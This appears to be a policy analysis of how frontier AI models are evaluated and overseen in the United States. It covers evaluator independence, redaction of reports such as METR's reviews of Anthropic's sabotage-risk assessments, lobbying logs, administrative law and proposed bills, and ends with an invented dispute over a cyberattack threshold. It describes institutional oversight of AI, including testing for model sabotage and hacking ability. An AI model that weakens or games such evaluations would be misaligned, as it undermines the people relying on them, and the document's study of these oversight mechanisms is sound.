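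Recusal rules keep testers away from companies in which they have a personal stake. American rules already do much of this, but they let a tester join a provider and immediately lobby on a general threshold that she helped to write. A one-year ban on such lobbying would prevent this. A ban on taking the job would be more expensive. Paying five departing testers $200,000 each to stay out of the industry for a year would cost CAISI $1 million, about a fifteenth of its funding, and the ban would also make recruitment harder. The evidence from banking that officials treat future employers leniently is weak, so the narrower ban looks like the better choice.

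A second evaluator makes it harder for a company to benefit from one evaluator's mistake or leniency. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. If they use the same flawed test, that chance stays close to 30%. Two evaluators who depend on the same company for access may also share a reason to be lenient.

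The number of possible evaluators is growing. In September 2026, California set up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But each additional evaluator gives thieves another target. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

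### What outside testers may publish

Publication helps outsiders notice when a test is too easy or a report understates what the evidence shows. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that, under the unpublished White House framework, the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods. But giving evaluators access does not determine what they may publish, or when.

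Delaying a report may matter more than redacting it. If a report on a model's hacking ability comes out a month after legislators vote on a hacking threshold, it can't affect their decision.

Redactions can still hide the evidence behind a conclusion. One remedy is to let the evaluator see and comment on what the company removed. For Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including their scope and the company's stated reasons for them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence.

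These arrangements are still weaker than formal oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which private information METR could disclose. Lucas Sato wrote that METR's cuts to its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had not affected the evaluation's conclusions. He considered a company review reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". If a government relies on a report to write a rule, someone other than the company should decide what to remove.

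Full disclosure could also help attackers, but testers can avoid most of this risk by withholding the exact tasks, working attack code and details of unfixed flaws. They can still publish the threshold, the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the model version tested and its score.

Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. The same limit would suit many findings about AI models, though some weaknesses can't be repaired quickly and may need longer. Each delay should have an end date, and an official with no stake in the product should decide whether to extend it. Otherwise companies and officials can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings.

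### Logs of meetings and company edits

A log of meetings and edits makes private influence on a test easier to trace. It should record who asked for a change, when, in what words, and what officials did about it. A 1993 executive order set a precedent by requiring the White House office that reviews federal rules to log its contacts with outsiders, and agencies to identify the changes made during review.

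Logging companies' requests takes staff time and may make engineers more guarded. It fails if the entries are vague or if companies make their important requests informally. Staff would therefore have to log informal requests too, but only those about a test, threshold or rule. They would not need to log routine technical help, such as an engineer explaining how to start the model.

Outsiders can object to a company's request to government only if they know what it says. A leak in October 2026 gave them that chance, though the request concerned legislation rather than testing. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had circulated a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill to a few congressional offices. The draft let the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, meaning $1 billion in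 damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. Politico obtained the draft, and safety advocates called it too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said that the company would change the draft's language on preemption and reconsider its risk thresholds.

### What American administrative law requires

Open comment lets independent experts and smaller companies challenge a threshold before officials adopt it. However, the process takes months, and large companies can submit more than anyone else. Officials also cannot hold open comment on a classified threshold, such as the cyber threshold in the June 2026 executive order, although they could invite comments on an unclassified summary.

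The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite comments on most binding rules, consider them and explain the final decision. Agencies can skip the comment process for general policy statements, internal procedures, urgent cases, and military or foreign affairs functions.

The White House framework probably does not need public comment if it is really voluntary, because a document that binds nobody is usually a policy statement, which is exempt. The National Security Agency's part in the reviews may also be exempt as a military function.

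A government agency may have to invite public comment on a scheme even if joining it is voluntary. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a workplace safety programme that employers could choose to join. The department planned to inspect certain dangerous workplaces unless their owners joined, which meant doing more than the law required. Joining reduced the chance of an inspection by 70% to 90%. The court ruled that the department needed to invite public comment because it was using inspections to pressure employers.

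An AI developer would have a similar argument if officials threatened to restrict any model that skipped the review. The nonprofit suing for the framework's records already calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The directive that took two Anthropic models offline in June makes such a threat believable, but it predates the framework, and no explicit threat is public. The directive also used export-control powers, which are among the hardest to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act because Congress has largely exempted them from it.

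Agencies must also publish their general policies. If they fail to publish one, they can't hold a company to it unless the company actually knew its terms. This protection would help a start-up that officials left out of the August briefing more than it would help OpenAI.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups of outsiders that advise the government. According to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), the law requires such a committee to have a charter, a defined purpose and fairly balanced membership, and to open its meetings and records to the public. The three watchdog groups filed the complaint in November over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future warfare whose members include Elon Musk. A critic quoted in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) accused the Pentagon of presenting the panel as a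 "contractor-like service".

The AI framework is a harder case. Project Meridian has named members, a founding memo and a deadline for recommendations. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a federal appeals court looked for those features: an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. It also distinguished a group's advice from advice that people give individually.

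The August briefing probably falls outside the Act, because officials were mainly giving companies information. The July consultation comes closer to being covered, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly submitted joint edits, which looks like group advice from a fixed membership for a specific purpose. But if the companies organised themselves and officials only read their edits, a court would probably not call them a government committee. The case for calling them one would be much stronger if there were an email in which officials asked the three to agree on a common position.

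Such an email could be hard to obtain. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it found in response to Protect Democracy's request. These pages include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. One reason the government gave for withholding the framework was an exemption for internal deliberations, which seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already shown to companies.

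### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the question of public comment by statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and his co-sponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require all regulations under the act to follow the ordinary comment procedure. The bill grew out of the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

The bill gives the main oversight role to a new civilian official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to do the assessments. The commerce secretary could separately suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This arrangement keeps testers and rule-writers apart, though the secretary would appoint the under secretary and could suspend a model without her agreement.

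The assessments would cover developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A developer would have to give its assessor timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Government staff could demand an assessor's full report and supporting materials, or order an extra assessment, but the bill gives them no explicit right to test an unreleased model themselves.

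The assessor would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, security or privacy, and would have to describe and justify each cut. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, but ordinary citizens could not. The bill also exempts the assessment materials from freedom-of-information requests.

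Each developer would choose its own assessor and presumably pay for the work, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require assessors to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would also shield assessors from almost all lawsuits, which removes another reason to be careful.

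A less noticeable weakness is that the under secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies and models the act covers. Companies could therefore lobby the under secretary to reduce their duties, while an expert who thought the law covered too few models would have to persuade Congress to amend it.

The bill would also restrict how the government uses its other powers. To limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials would have to use the act's emergency procedure, which includes written reasons, a hearing if the company asks for one, and court review of a final order. An order like the one against Anthropic in June might have needed to meet these requirements, depending on the government's stated reason.

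States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning incident reporting, third-party audits or transparency about catastrophic risks. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether laws like SB 53 would remain in force. If they did not, there could be a gap in requirements, because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish the safety frameworks that federal law would require.

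The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in early January, its supporters could reintroduce it in a House with a large Democratic majority.

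### Compulsory testing by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit systems above a computing threshold for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

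This would give officials firmer access than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer launch a model between two six-monthly reports. It would also avoid relying on assessors that developers choose. But the government would need many more testers of its own, and a queue at the Energy Department could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also backs a federal testing role and included one in her principles for AI regulation in October (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in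 AI safety framework*).

### An invented dispute over a threshold

Suppose CAISI has a legal right to early access, and a separate office writes the rules. That office proposes extra duties for any model that completes at least 10 of 25 simulated cyberattacks. During early access, a large company called Alder submits a model that completes 13.

Alder objects that the 40% threshold is too easy to reach, because six of the tasks include a screenshot that gives away a password. It asks officials to apply the threshold only to the other 19. CAISI logs the request, its date, the people who made it and its effect on Alder's score. A second evaluator then examines the six tasks without knowing who complained, and finds that the screenshots give away the password in four tasks but the other two are sound.

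CAISI can correct a faulty task but can't decide which models the rule covers. The rule-writing office decides that, and it proposes to keep the 40% threshold and drop the four faulty tasks. It publishes the proposal, Alder's request and the second evaluator's findings for 60 days of comment. It withholds the tasks and keeps Alder's score private until the model launches or 90 days pass, whichever comes first.

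A smaller company, Birch, reads the proposal and asks CAISI for its model's score under each version. Birch's model can't read images, so the screenshots didn't help it. It completed nine of the 25 tasks and none of the six disputed tasks.

| Version of the test | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| Original 25 tasks | 13 of 25 (52%), covered | 9 of 25 (36%), not covered |
| Alder's request: drop six tasks | 7 of 19 (37%), not covered | 9 of 19 (47%), covered |
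| Officials' proposal: drop four tasks | 9 of 21 (43%), covered | 9 of 21 (43%), covered |
| Birch's suggestion: repair the four tasks | 11 of 25 (44%), covered | 9 of 25 (36%), not covered |

Alder's request would have exempted its own model and covered Birch's, even if Alder had never thought about Birch. The officials' proposal would also have covered Birch's model, by removing four tasks that the model had fairly failed. Birch comments that officials should delete the screenshots but keep the tasks. They agree and retest Alder's model, which completes two of the four repaired tasks.

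The process adds several months and a second round of testing, but it produces a better test than either Alder or the officials had proposed. If the office had rejected Birch's suggestion without explanation, Birch could have challenged a binding rule in court. Under the June 2026 order, the cyber threshold is classified, so a company in Birch's position could not have read the proposal, and officials might have heard only from Alder.
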